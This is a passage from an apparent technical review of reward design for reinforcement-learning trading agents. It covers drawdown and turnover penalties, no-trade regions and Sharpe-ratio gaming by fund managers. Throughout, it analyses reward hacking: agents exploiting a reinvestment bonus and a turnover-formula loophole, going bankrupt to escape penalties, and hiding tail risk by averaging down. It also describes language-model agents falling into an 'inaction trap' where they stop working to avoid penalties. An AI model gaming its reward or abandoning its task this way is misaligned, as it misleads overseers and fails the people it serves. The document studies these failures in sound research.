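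### Why the agent must observe its peak

Suppose two accounts each hold 90,000 dollars in the same shares on the same day. One has never been worth more, and the other peaked at 120,000. Under a level penalty, the first incurs no penalty and the second is penalised for a drawdown of 25%. An agent that observes only prices, cash and holdings cannot distinguish the two accounts, so it must act identically in both. Its estimate of future reward averages over the peaks that such an account might have had, and much of the penalty is indistinguishable from noise to the agent.

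*PPO-HRAP* avoids this by including the current drawdown in the agent's observations. The reward in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* contains a squared drawdown penalty, but the agent observes only cash, prices, holdings, technical indicators and news scores, not its peak or drawdown. If the penalty is on maximum drawdown, the agent must also observe the largest drawdown so far. In an episode of fixed length, it also needs to know how many days remain, because the effect of a loss on total reward depends on how long the penalty will last.

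### Timid at the peak, risk-neutral below it

Suppose the reward is each day's profit minus 0.01 times the current drawdown, with profit measured as a fraction of the peak. The account is at its peak, 252 trading days remain, and the agent considers one small bet, after which it will hold cash. If it wins an amount G, the peak rises with the account and the drawdown stays at zero, so the total reward is G. If it loses an amount L, it gives up L in profit and then pays 0.01 × L on each of 252 days. The loss costs

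L + 252 × 0.01 × L = 3.52L

so a bet at even odds must pay more than 3.5 to 1. A day in the share fund, with gains of 1.065 for every 1 of losses, falls far short.

When the account is well below its peak, a loss still reduces the reward by 3.52 times its size, but a gain now raises it by the same multiple, because it also reduces the drawdown on all the remaining days. Since gains and losses are weighted equally, the agent takes any bet with a positive average, however large, provided that a win would not carry the account past its peak. The penalty therefore puts a kink in the agent's valuation of wealth at the peak and leaves it linear on both sides.

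A client would find this behaviour odd both at the peak and below it. At a peak of 100,000 dollars, the agent refuses a bet that wins 1,000 dollars with probability 0.6 and loses 1,000 otherwise. A client with utility 1 − 1/x, where x is wealth, values that bet at about 190 dollars. If the account has dropped to 70,000, the agent accepts a bet of 30,000 at the same odds because the average gain is positive. The client's certainty equivalent with that bet is 62,500 dollars, so the client would pay 7,500 to avoid it.

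The agent also becomes less timid at its peak as the year goes on. With n days left, a loss lowers the reward by 1 + 0.01n times its size, a multiple of 1.5 with 50 days left and almost 1 on the last day. Discounting also lowers the multiple. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, it is 1.92 at the start of the year instead of 3.52. If the agent keeps trading after the bet, it can win back its losses, which lowers the multiple further, but a loss from the peak still lowers the reward by more than an equal gain raises it.

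An experiment with real market data found a similar pattern. Nakayama and Sawaki (2023), in *Causal Inference on Investment Constraints and Non-stationarity in Dynamic Portfolio Optimization*, trained simple agents to move money between US shares and Treasury bonds, using daily data from 2000 to 2023. Each agent received a signal, correct 60% of the time, about which asset would do better over the next five days. One version of the reward subtracted 1 whenever the account was more than 5% below its value at the start of the year. When the account was above that threshold and the signal favoured shares, the penalised agent chose shares less often than an unpenalised agent did in the first three quarters, by 15, 3 and 18 percentage points, but 6 points more often in the last quarter.

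Another version set the penalty at 1 for losses beyond 5% and 2 for losses beyond 10%. Past 10%, further losses did not increase the penalty, but a recovery would reduce it. In that range, the penalised agent usually chose shares more often than the unpenalised one, by up to 11 points when the signal favoured shares and up to 16 when it favoured bonds, though the third quarter was an exception. Nakayama and Sawaki concluded that the agent was taking risk to escape the penalty. They measured losses from the start of the year instead of from a peak, and tested the agents on their training data, so the numbers are rough, but one would expect this penalty to change behaviour at the threshold in this way.

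### What squaring changes

Squaring the drawdown removes the kink in the penalty at the peak. With a penalty of 0.1 × d² a day, where d is the drawdown as a fraction of the peak, a 1% drawdown that lasts for the remaining 252 days adds a total penalty of 0.25%, while a 10% drawdown adds 25%. The agent can therefore tolerate small dips and still has a strong reason to avoid deep ones.

Below the peak, however, squaring makes the agent raise its stakes as its losses grow. Let N be the number of days left, and let x be the change in wealth from one bet, as a fraction of the peak. The bet changes the total penalty from λNd² to λN(d − x)². If no outcome carries the account past its peak, the bet is worth

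(1 + 2λNd) × mean of x − λN × mean of x²

The reward for a positive average return grows with the drawdown d, but the penalty for uncertainty does not. Suppose the agent chooses its stake once, on an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, and then moves into cash. At the peak it stakes 1.0% of its wealth. It stakes 2.7% of its remaining wealth at 10% below the peak, 5.5% at 20% below and 14% at 40% below. A client with utility 1 − 1/x would stake about 10% at every level of wealth.

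The agent behaves like the mean-variance investor whom Cui and colleagues studied, with a target 2% above the peak.

*Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces* defends squaring on the opposite grounds, that the penalty's gradient grows with drawdown and so puts increasing pressure on the agent to reduce its exposure. The gradient does grow, but it rewards a smaller drawdown rather than smaller exposure. An agent in cash stays as far below its peak as it was, and can get closer only by making a winning bet.

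In tests on 30 technology-heavy US stocks from 2019 to 2023, that paper's agent had a maximum drawdown of 42.5%, against 36.7% for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. It lost 9.8% in March and April 2020, when the equal holding gained 2.5%, and 38.9% in 2022, when the equal holding lost 29.0%. The raised stakes probably don't explain these results, because the penalty is so heavy compared with the reward for profit that the best policy would hold almost no shares. The trained agent was nowhere near that policy. It probably failed to learn it, and leaving the peak out of its inputs cannot have helped.

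### Free risk under a maximum penalty

A penalty on maximum drawdown, which *HARLF* includes in its reward, leads to different behaviour because a drawdown adds no penalty unless it exceeds the worst one so far. Suppose an account peaks at 100,000 dollars, falls to 80,000 and climbs back to 100,000. The maximum drawdown of the episode is now 20%, and the agent can lose another 20,000 without raising it. It will therefore accept a bet that wins 20,000 dollars with probability 0.55 and loses 20,000 otherwise, because the average is positive and the penalty is the same either way. A client with utility 1 − 1/x would pay about 2,000 dollars to avoid that bet. If the account grows to 150,000, the agent can lose 30,000 without raising the penalty.

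The same agent is cautious at 80,000 dollars, the bottom of its worst fall, because any further loss sets a new maximum. After it has recovered, it is reckless, so one bad month early in an episode can leave it free to take large risks for the rest of the episode. An agent with a level penalty is instead careful at the peak and indifferent to risk at 80,000 dollars.

Each time the maximum drawdown rises, the designer can subtract λ times the increase, rather than subtracting the whole penalty at the end. This gives the same total and more frequent feedback, but the agent can still fall as far as its previous maximum drawdown without further penalty. Maximum drawdown is also noisy, because each path yields only one value. *Drawdown* (2014) therefore treats it as a random variable with its own distribution, and measures risk by the average of the worst cases.

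### The crash seller again

An agent can also avoid drawdown penalties by choosing assets that rarely fall. The table compares the previous section's ordinary assets (A) with its crash seller (B), which has a 0.1% chance each month of losing 90%. It gives the average of each penalised quantity over a year of monthly steps, calculated from the true odds.

| Penalised quantity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
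| Drawdown, average over the 12 months | about 3% | 0.6% |
| Squared drawdown, average over the 12 months | about 0.0023 | 0.0053 |
| Total of all increases | about 11% | 1.1% |
| Maximum drawdown | more than 4% | 1.1% |

B also has the higher average return, so it beats A under three of the four penalties at any weight. A can win only under the squared penalty, because the crash is fairly likely. If the probability of a crash falls to 0.02% a month, B's average squared drawdown drops to about 0.0011 and B beats A under all four penalties. A client with a risk aversion of 4 would still consider a month of B as bad as a sure loss of about 5%.

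This is because B is at or near its peak in about 99% of years, whereas ordinary assets spend much of their time a few per cent below their last high. The agent is penalised for holding those assets month after month. A designer who replaces a volatility penalty with a level, increase or maximum penalty because "investors fear drawdowns" therefore makes selling crash insurance more attractive.

### Resetting the peak or ending the episode

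A level or squared penalty builds up for as long as the account is below its peak, so an agent can lose less reward by ending the episode early. Suppose an account is 40% below its peak with 252 days left, and the penalty is again 0.01 × d a day. Holding cash for all 252 days reduces the reward by 252 × 0.01 × 0.4, or 1.008 in units of the peak. Losing all the remaining money today reduces it by only 0.61, which is the 0.6 loss plus a penalty of 0.01 for one day at a drawdown of 100%. If bankruptcy ends the episode, the agent scores better by going bankrupt on purpose than by holding cash, and this is true for any drawdown above about 29%. Subtracting the penalty for all the unused days when an episode ends early fixes this.

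Resetting the peak has a similar effect. If training consists of separate quarters and each begins with a new peak, an account can lose 10% in each of four quarters, or 34% in all, without ever showing a drawdown above 10%. *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading* (Hsieh, 2023) deliberately builds a reset into a trading rule. The rule shrinks positions so that drawdown cannot pass a limit, and near the limit it almost stops trading. It then sets the measured drawdown back to zero and resumes with smaller trades. With a limit of 10% on a world share fund between January 2020 and September 2022, the restarts turned a loss of 8.4% into a gain of 21.0%. But each restart allows another fall of up to 10%. Two successive falls of 9% add up to a loss of 17%, yet a reward that used the restarted drawdown would record neither fall as more than 9%.

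The same incentive exists for an investor who lives off a portfolio and wants to minimise the chance that wealth drops below a set fraction of its peak before death. *Optimal Investment to Minimize the Probability of Drawdown* (2015) notes that when the peak is low enough, the best plan may be to keep it from rising and gamble on dying before a drawdown occurs, because a higher peak would raise the level below which wealth must not fall. In this case, according to *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Drawdown under Constant Consumption* (2015), the investor holds less in shares as wealth rises towards the peak, so this investor too takes the most risk after losses. An investor with an infinite horizon cannot count on dying first, and the best plan is to let the peak rise until wealth is large enough to pay for spending without risk.

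Steady spending can make some drawdown unavoidable. For that case, *Minimizing the Expected Lifetime Spent in Drawdown under Proportional Consumption* (2015) minimises the expected time below the threshold instead of the probability of reaching it. This resembles a daily penalty, except that every day below the threshold counts equally, however deep the drawdown.

### What a drawdown penalty costs a risk-averse client

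In the examples so far, the penalised agent was otherwise rewarded only for profit. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (Cohen, Hebner and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty to an objective that was already risk-averse. It used the Merton problem, a standard finance problem in which an investor continuously divides wealth between risky assets and a safe one. The market contained 100 large US stocks, with average returns and correlations estimated from five years of data, and the horizon was one month. The utility of final wealth x was −e^(−x), and starting wealth averaged 1.

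Cohen and colleagues set the reward to the utility of final wealth minus ten times the integrated drawdown, which is drawdown (in units of wealth) added up over time. They gave the agent a smoothed version of its peak to observe, which rises towards wealth whenever wealth exceeds it. They compared the trained policy with the best policy for final wealth alone, and with a simple rule that follows that best policy but cuts its positions when wealth is below the smoothed peak.

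| Policy | Certainty equivalent after the drawdown penalty | Mean integrated drawdown | Certainty equivalent of final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the penalty | 1.3380 | 0.0038 | 1.4482 |
| Best for final wealth | 1.3100 | 0.0078 | 1.6133 |
| Best for final wealth, with cuts below the peak | 1.2726 | 0.0080 | 1.4178 |

The trained policy cut integrated drawdown by 51% and scored best on the penalised objective, so the training worked. But the certainty equivalent of final wealth fell from 1.6133 to 1.4482, a loss of about a sixth of the average starting wealth. A client who minds drawdowns for their own sake, perhaps because they might panic and withdraw their money, may accept that loss. If the client cares about final wealth instead, the penalty makes the policy too cautious, because the utility function already accounted for risk.

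The simple rule of cutting positions after losses slightly increased integrated drawdown. This is the more surprising result, because many designers hope a drawdown penalty will teach the agent to do this. Smaller positions reduce further losses but also slow recovery, and in a market with high expected returns the slower recovery mattered more.

The simulated market and the smoothed peak both limit how far these numbers apply to other settings. Simulated prices never jump, and the agent can borrow without limit and knows the average returns exactly, which is why a month of trading appears to be worth 60% of starting wealth. The smoothed peak adjusts so slowly that if wealth rises, stays up for a week and then falls back, less than a fifth of the lost gain counts as drawdown.

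### Eleven reward terms in currency trading

Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, tested a much more complicated reward. The agent started with 100,000 dollars, could use leverage of up to 30, and traded euros against dollars every hour. It could open and close positions, add to a winning position, or add to a losing one, which is called averaging down. Buying more at a lower price reduces the average price paid, so the position needs a smaller rebound to break even.

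The full reward has eleven terms. Profit after costs has a weight of 1, and another term penalises each increase in drawdown, more heavily once the drawdown is severe. Separate terms penalise volatility, transaction costs, frequent trading, heavy borrowing, invalid orders and forced liquidation, and one gives a small bonus for holding profitable positions. Averaging down has a penalty weight of 0.12, more than twice the 0.05 for adding to winners.

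Saidd trained seven agents, starting with a reward for profit alone (r1) and adding more terms at each step up to the full reward (r7). The last column gives the average depth of averaging down, which is the number of times the agent had added to a losing position.

| Reward | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Maximum drawdown | Averaging down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.412 | 27.79% | 10.48% | 0.121 |
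| r2 | 0.237 | 12.20% | 8.60% | 0.127 |
| r3 | 0.638 | 41.20% | 5.44% | 0.138 |
| r4 | 0.687 | 43.21% | 5.68% | 0.144 |
| r5 | 0.589 | 41.74% | 4.12% | 0.156 |
| r6 | 0.410 | 24.58% | 7.70% | 0.089 |
| r7 | 0.765 | 57.09% | 2.31% | 0.169 |

Adding penalties did not steadily improve the result. The second agent did worse than the one trained on profit alone, and the sixth lost most of the progress made by the three before it. Saidd concludes that the terms interact and that designers should treat reward design as a series of controlled experiments. The results are weak evidence for this, because each version was trained only once, with the same random seed, and one unlucky run could explain any of the dips. All the figures also come from the training data. Saidd states both limits and does not claim that the results would carry over to new data.

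The paper gives too little attention to the last column. The agents with the smallest drawdowns also averaged down the most. At the other end, the main exception was r6, which averaged down the least but had only a middling drawdown. The agent with the full reward averaged down more than any other, even though its reward penalised doing so.

A further test varied which ways of adding to a position the agent could use, training a new agent for each case.

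| Permitted additions | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.568 | −16.54% | 16.74% |
| To winning positions | −0.136 | −2.48% | 5.73% |
| To losing positions | 0.319 | 8.94% | 4.63% |
| Both | 0.355 | 13.08% | 6.79% |

Permitting averaging down went with a fall in maximum drawdown from 16.74% to 4.63%, the lowest of the four. Part of this difference arises because the baseline agent, which could not add to positions, lost money, and its drawdown nearly equals its total loss. Another agent in the study, limited to three actions (hold, aim for a long position, aim for a short one), had a maximum drawdown of only 0.29%. The agent with both kinds of addition returned 13.08% here, while the full-reward agent in the earlier table, which also had both, returned 57.09%. Because similar agents differed this much, one run of each is not enough to determine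 how averaging down affected drawdown.

### How averaging down can hide tail risk

Saidd does not describe the averaging down as gaming, and the published figures are not enough to tell whether it was. This is worth checking because averaging down can produce returns like those from selling crash insurance, even when the agent has no insurance to sell. Suppose a price moves up or down by one dollar with equal probability. An agent buys one unit, doubles its holding after every fall, and sells everything after the first rise. It is then exactly one dollar ahead. After two falls, for example, it has lost 1 + 2 dollars and then gains 4. If its money runs out after six falls in a row, it has lost 63 dollars. It therefore wins one dollar with probability 63/64 and loses 63 with probability 1/64. The average is zero because the market is fair, but the agent has an even chance of winning 44 times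 in a row before its first 63-dollar loss.

Drawdown is only a partial warning of risk because it measures how far the account fell before the rebound, but not how large a position the agent held at the bottom. Two accounts can both be 4% below their peaks, but if the price fell again, one would lose a further 1% and the other 8%. If the price rises instead, the account with the larger position recovers sooner and ends with the better drawdown record.

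The agent in this study could easily learn which falls would reverse, because it trained for a million steps on 20,000 hours of prices, or about fifty passes over the same history. The evaluation used that history too, so the agent could safely buy during falls it had already seen reverse.

The reward also caps the penalty for a disaster. Forced liquidation has a weight of 2, but the total reward for any hour cannot go below −1. The penalty is therefore the same whether liquidation destroys 30% or 70% of the account in that hour.

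Other details suggest a smaller danger. The simulator caps how often the agent can add to a losing position, and the full-reward agent's yearly volatility was only 4.1%, so its typical positions must have been modest. The size of the danger is still uncertain, because an average depth of 0.169 could mean one addition about 17% of the time or four additions about 4% of the time, and the second is far more dangerous.

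A reviewer could check this with fairly little work. The simulator already logs every step, so a plot of position size against open loss would show whether the largest positions coincide with the largest losses. The data also include 5,000 later hours, from 2025, that no reported experiment used. The most direct test would be to take each moment at which the agent had just averaged down, replace the prices that followed with a continued fall of a few per cent, and let the policy keep trading. If the agent kept adding to its position until the simulator liquidated the account, its maximum drawdown of 2.31% would reflect a history in which prices recovered in time. If it cut its losses across several training seeds, the low drawdown would be much better evidence of caution.

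## Penalising trading, and policies that stop acting

Every purchase or sale loses a little money to commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the price movement that a large order causes. An agent that trades on noise pays these costs and gets nothing in return. Most designers subtract the costs from the agent's wealth, and many also subtract a turnover penalty that doesn't correspond to any real charge.

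### Real costs and extra penalties

Real trading costs belong in the true objective because they reduce the client's final wealth by the amount charged. A turnover penalty on top of those costs is a proxy for overtrading, and it penalises good trades as much as wasteful ones.

Suppose an agent can make a trade with an expected gain of 8 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) and real costs of 5. On 100,000 dollars, the trade earns 80 dollars on average and costs 50, so the client is 30 dollars better off. If the designer adds a turnover penalty of another 5 basis points, the trade scores 8 − 5 − 5 = −2 and the agent refuses it. With the same costs and penalty, the agent will refuse any trade with an expected gain between 5 and 10 basis points, which improves its score but loses the client money on average.

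A penalty on trading affects the agent in the same way as a higher trading cost. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) notes that in its own reward, where costs grow with the square of the trade, a turnover penalty of the same form is mathematically identical to a higher cost. That reward also has a term that keeps the policy close to a reference policy centred near the current holdings. Tightening this term also reduces trading, so a reward can limit turnover without an explicit turnover penalty.

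Published rewards often blur the distinction between trading costs and added penalties. *GIFT* (2026) says its proportional trading cost "penalizes turnover", although it is an ordinary cost. *AlphaZeroBeta* suggests setting the penalty weight to match typical costs, which is reasonable if the reward doesn't already deduct them. *PPO-HRAP* deducts both a real cost of 10 basis points and a penalty of 15 basis points on each dollar traded.

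Even so, its agent traded 51 times the value of its portfolio during the three-year test on US shares, at a real cost of about 5% of wealth. The fixed rule that supplies 60% of each position probably caused this trading. The rule can cut its target from 100% in shares to 50% when the VIX rises, and the penalty affects only the learned part of the position.

One good argument for an extra penalty is that an agent trained on a limited history learns some patterns that were only luck, so its trades look better in training than they turn out to be. If real gains average half of what the agent has learned to expect, a trade that seems to earn 8 basis points earns 4 on average, which doesn't cover a trading cost of 5. The agent should then trade only when the apparent gain is at least 10 basis points, and adding a penalty of 5 to the cost sets that threshold. The right penalty depends on how much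 training exaggerates the gains, which a designer can estimate by comparing profit per trade in training with profit per trade on later data.

### When the best policy is to do nothing

A good policy may trade very rarely even when the reward includes only real trading costs and no added penalty. In 1990, Davis and Norman studied an investor who divides wealth between a bank account and a share, and pays a fixed percentage on every transaction. They showed that the investor should not trade while the fraction of wealth in shares stays between two limits, a range called the no-trade region. At a limit, the investor should trade just enough to stay inside.

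Not trading is right when the portfolio is close enough to its ideal mix, because correcting it would cost more than it gains. The harm from a deviation grows with the square of its size, whereas the cost of correcting it grows in proportion to its size.

Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe (2012), in *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs*, give a formula for the limits when costs are small:

limits ≈ π ± [ (3/(4a)) × π² × (1 − π)² × ε ]^(1/3)

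Here π is the ideal fraction in shares if trading were free, *a* is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and ε is the gap between buying and selling prices as a fraction of the buying price. The earlier client with a risk aversion of 4 had an ideal fraction of 62.5%. With a gap of 0.1%, this client should not trade while the fraction is between 60.3% and 64.7%. With a gap of 1%, the band widens to 57.8% to 67.2%.

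At a yearly volatility of 16%, a portfolio that starts at its ideal allocation takes about four months on average to reach the edge of the narrower band. An agent that hasn't traded for three months may therefore be acting exactly as it should.

An extra penalty does much less damage here than in the earlier example, because the band's width grows only with the cube root of the charge. Doubling the charge widens the band by just 26%. A penalty as large as the real cost therefore barely affects an agent that trades only to keep its mix of assets steady, but it can ruin one that relies on small, short-lived gains.

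The band doesn't justify staying in cash, because 0% in shares is far below 60.3%. Low turnover also doesn't show that an agent has learned anything. *PPO-HRAP* tested simpler agents on funds that track the Nasdaq-100 and the Dow Jones index, including one rewarded for profit alone and one with a level drawdown penalty. Both bought shares once and held them for three years, so the penalty made no visible difference.

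Idleness can also be a sensible response to a poor simulator. In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Frey and colleagues (2025) used a year of orders for Amazon shares to train an agent as a market maker, which offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The agent learned to do nothing most of the time, and a penalty on its inventory of shares made it idle even more often. None of the learned strategies made a profit, and a version that had to place orders at every step did much worse. Mohl and colleagues suspect the simulator is the cause, because it cancels unfilled orders at each step and the agent keeps losing its place in the queue. If they are right, a penalty for idleness would have increased the agent's losses.

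Removing penalties doesn't guarantee that an agent will trade either. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026), the agent without penalties on high inventory and low cash was the one that almost stopped trading, probably by quoting prices that nobody would accept. Episodes there ended if the agent ran out of cash or its inventory fell below zero, neither of which can happen to an agent that never trades.

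### A portfolio system that stopped trading

*A Three-Phase Foundation Model for Tax-Aware Personalized Portfolio Management* (Pishehvar, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a collapse. Its sole author has applied for a patent on the system, so the paper deserves some caution, but it is unusually open about what went wrong. The system is meant for private investors with different goals, such as growth or preserving capital. In the experiments, it managed ten large US stocks. At each step, the policy produced a target weight for each stock (its intended fraction of the account) and a label of HOLD, BUY or SELL.

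In early experiments, the policy drifted into cash. Holding incurs no trading costs and still benefits when the market rises. Pishehvar found that giving every stock a weight of zero was a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the policy improved its score. The fix was to make cash an explicit option that gets a share of the account alongside the stocks, so the policy has to choose how much cash to hold at every step.

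The labels caused the next collapse. The policy learned to output HOLD for every stock in all conditions, and because the labels could block trades, turnover fell to zero. Pishehvar changed the simulator so that it now trades whenever a target weight differs from the current one by more than a percentage point, regardless of the label.

The reward also gained several terms to keep the agent invested and active:

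- at every step, a charge of 0.3 times the fraction of the account in cash above 5%, with a further charge when the market rises;
- a charge of 0.005 when the agent has not traded for more than ten steps;
- a bonus for spending the proceeds of sales in the same step, proportional to the fraction spent.

According to Pishehvar, some policies in preliminary experiments exploited the bonus by trading heavily, which made training unstable. The simulator therefore blocks further purchases once the trades in a step exceed 25% of the account.

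The last repair was meant to stop the labels from collapsing to HOLD again by rewarding the policy for keeping some randomness in its choice of label. The printed formula has the wrong sign, so it rewards the policy for becoming more predictable once its randomness is low. This may only be a misprint.

The penalty for holding cash conflicts with what some clients want. When the goal is to preserve capital, the reward subtracts three times the current drawdown. Holding the whole account in cash subtracts 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 per step, as much as a drawdown of 9.5%. Yet the system assigns this goal to a client who asks for an emergency fund, for whom cash is the obvious choice.

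The published test can't show whether the repairs produced useful trading. It covers 14 trading days in June 2026 and leaves out trading costs, so it can't measure the losses from trading too much. An equal mix of the ten stocks lost 8.0%, while the part of the system trained to preserve capital and the part trained to follow momentum each lost about 4.8%. Holding 60% in the equal mix and 40% in cash would also have lost 4.8%. Pishehvar acknowledges that the test is too short for firm conclusions, and the advantage over the equal mix disappeared in the 60-day and 90-day tests.

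### Free trades in the turnover formula

The system also has a turnover penalty, and its formula leaves a large gap. Pishehvar reasons that selling one stock to buy another is a single decision, so the penalty applies only to

net turnover = max(0, τ − (S + min(B, S)) × ρ / V)

where τ is total turnover, S is the money raised by sales, B is the money spent on purchases, ρ is the fraction of the proceeds spent in the same step, and V is the value of the account.

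Suppose the agent sells its entire portfolio of 100,000 dollars and immediately spends the proceeds on shares. Then S and B are both 100,000, ρ is 1, and the formula subtracts 2 from turnover. Total turnover is also 2, because the agent has sold and bought the full value of the account, so the penalty is zero and the agent also collects the full bonus. If the simulator deducts real trading costs during training, those still apply, but the term meant to discourage overtrading adds nothing to them.

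This is an inference from the formula, because Pishehvar reports that policies exploited the bonus but not which trades they made. Selling and rebuying the same stock may not be possible, since the simulator normally trades only the difference between old and new weights. An agent could get the same result by swapping five stocks for the other five and swapping back at the next step.

The 25% limit makes these swaps smaller, but the agent still gains reward from them. It can sell 12.5% of the account and buy other stocks with the money without exceeding the limit or incurring a turnover penalty. The bonus depends on the fraction of the proceeds spent, so selling and reinvesting 2% of the account earns as much bonus as doing the same with 12%. The 2% trade also avoids the penalty for not trading.

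Pishehvar tested the bonus in 100 random markets. Selling and immediately buying earned an average reward of 0.025, against −0.018 for selling and keeping the cash. The test did not compare either strategy with leaving the portfolio alone, which is what an agent inside its no-trade band should do.

### The inaction trap

Agents outside finance can also learn to stop acting. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, studied language models that carry out tasks such as making phone calls or resolving support requests. The agent receives an outcome reward for completing the task and a penalty for each action that breaks a rule, such as calling outside business hours. Li and Shi found that using the penalty alone leads to an "inaction trap", because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules.

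Their explanation of how training falls into the trap also applies when there is an outcome reward. In their training method, the agent attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt's reward differs from the group's average. If every attempt fails, the outcome reward is the same for all of them, so the agent learns only from differences in the penalties. The easiest way to reduce the penalties is to act less. On hard tasks, the agent can learn to do this before it has ever succeeded.

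A trading agent is in a similar position early in training. Every trade incurs a penalty of 5 basis points, but the profit varies widely. If daily returns vary by 1%, the average profit of 156 one-day trades is still uncertain by about 8 basis points, which is as large as the expected gain of the trade in the first example. The agent can easily learn that trading is penalised before it learns that some trades earn more than the penalty.

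Li and Shi compared five reward signals by training a 30-billion-parameter language model to prove mathematical theorems, with three runs for each signal. A penalty for failed proof steps alone reduced success to almost zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress prevented this collapse in only one run, which reached perfect success. The three signals without penalties kept the model working in every run. With so few runs, the sizes of the differences mean little.

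Penalties worked much better alongside a reward for success. In a test where a smaller model issued commands on a real computer system, a penalty for destructive commands cut rule violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, averaged over five runs. The agent also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4. However, it completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that complete most of their tasks.

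Li and Shi draw four rules from these and other experiments:

- penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a mere lack of progress;
- keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act;
- pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action;
- make sure that the agent sometimes performs the correct action early in training, and that it can't earn the credit in some easier way.

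Li and Shi chose to penalise actions that are unnecessary for success, such as calling at midnight to resolve a billing dispute. A turnover penalty fits this approach badly because a trading agent cannot earn much without trading, so the penalty discourages the task itself. A similar problem appeared in their airline customer service experiments, where general rules such as "confirm before calling" made the agent stop taking risky actions altogether, and it collapsed within a few rounds of training. Rules based on the airline's own policies avoided the collapse, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone.

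Credits need to be designed as carefully as penalties. Pishehvar's bonus for reinvesting is the kind of credit that Li and Shi recommend, but it rewards an action that an agent can perform repeatedly without helping the client.

### Whether counter-penalties converge

Each repair to Pishehvar's reward addressed a real failure, but adding more repairs is unlikely to leave only good policies. The trade in the first example shows why. It has 8 basis points of expected gain, 5 of cost and 5 of penalty, so it scores −2 and the agent refuses it. If the designer adds a penalty of 3 basis points for each day without a trade, the full trade beats doing nothing, which now scores −3. But a trade one hundredth of the size scores −0.02 and also avoids the new penalty. The agent therefore makes the tiny trade every day, and the client still misses almost all of the profit.

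A charge that grows with the missing turnover avoids this, but its size has to be exactly right. If the agent loses 5 basis points for each unit of turnover below one full trade, the charge cancels the turnover penalty and the agent makes the good trade. If the charge is 12 basis points instead, a trade with no expected gain scores −10 and doing nothing scores −12, so the agent trades and pays real costs for no benefit. Even the best charge only restores the reward the designer had before adding the turnover penalty.

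In *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading*, Khubiyev, Semenov and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to choose daily positions in 61 cryptocurrencies. They observed that an ordinary turnover penalty often produces nearly static portfolios. Their alternative applies no penalty while daily turnover is between 0.3 and 1, and a penalty proportional to the distance outside that range. They conclude that this keeps the portfolio active. In their results, though, the minimum of 0.3 had almost no effect. A model trained with the new penalty had a turnover of 0.04 on test data, compared with 0.03 under the ordinary penalty and 0.04 for buying and holding.

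The result might have been worse if the model had traded as required. At a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded, a daily turnover of 0.3 costs about 11% of the portfolio a year, whether or not any trades are worth making. The experiment did not include trading costs.

Rewarding activity can increase activity without improving results. Li and Shi trained a model to fix software bugs, with credits for editing code and running tests. Productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to between 6 and 12, but the model still fixed essentially no bugs. They acknowledge that part of the increase follows directly from the credits. The model's habits improved in that it left fewer edits untested, but counting its actions would greatly overstate its progress.

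The theory gives no reason to expect convergence either. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to a sum of penalties and counter-penalties as well as to a single penalty, so such a sum is almost always hackable. Adding the terms one at a time, as Saidd did, makes it easier to find the one that caused a problem but doesn't make the final sum correct.

Pishehvar's changes to the simulator are more promising than the charges. One made cash an explicit choice, and the other stopped the HOLD label from blocking trades. Both fixed faults in how the simulator turned the policy's outputs into trades, and neither added a quantity for the agent to exploit. The agent can still choose to hold only cash, but it then does so because the reward favours cash or because it has learned badly.

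If the agent has learned badly, the designer can change where training starts without changing the reward. Li and Shi built a task in which the model had to request access before changing a protected file, which it never tried on its own. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely, but after a single demonstration the model succeeded every time on new examples. A designer could similarly start a trading agent from a simple rule that already invests and rebalances, so that it experiences the gains from holding shares before it learns to avoid the costs. Further training would still teach the agent to refuse the trade worth 8 basis points as long as the extra penalty of 5 remains.

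## How fund managers and banks gamed the same measures

The agents in the last three sections mostly traded a few shares or currencies in simulators, and few of them could sell options or hold assets that rarely trade. Fund managers and bank traders have been able to do both for decades, while clients, employers and regulators have judged them on Sharpe ratios, reported volatility and Value-at-Risk.

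### Selling insurance for a high Sharpe ratio

A manager with no skill at picking investments can raise a fund's Sharpe ratio by selling options. A put option pays its owner when a price falls below a set level, called the strike, and a call option pays when the price rises above it. The seller collects a premium upfront and owes any payout later.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out the best possible version of this strategy. Let p be the true probability of some market outcome, and q the probability that option prices imply for it. The strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio earns, in each outcome, an excess return of

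m + g × (1 − q/p)

where m is the strategy's average excess return and g is a positive constant. People pay more than the fair price for protection against a crash, so q/p is largest there, and the strategy takes its heaviest losses in a crash. In a boom q/p is small, but the return can never exceed m + g.

A manager can get close to the maximum Sharpe ratio by selling just two kinds of option. In one example, a share index has an expected return of 15% a year, a volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. For each unit of the index, the manager sells 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the starting price and 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above it. This raises the Sharpe ratio to 0.743, while the maximum for any strategy built on the index is 0.748. The table shows what the client gets, assuming the options are sold at standard model prices.

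| Change in the index over the year | Return with the sold options |
|---|---|
| +30% | +22% |
| +10% | +15% |
| 0% | +5% |
| −20% | −38% |
| −30% | −75% |

In this model the index falls by 20% or more in about one year in 125, and by 30% or more in about one year in 2,000, so a typical track record would contain neither.

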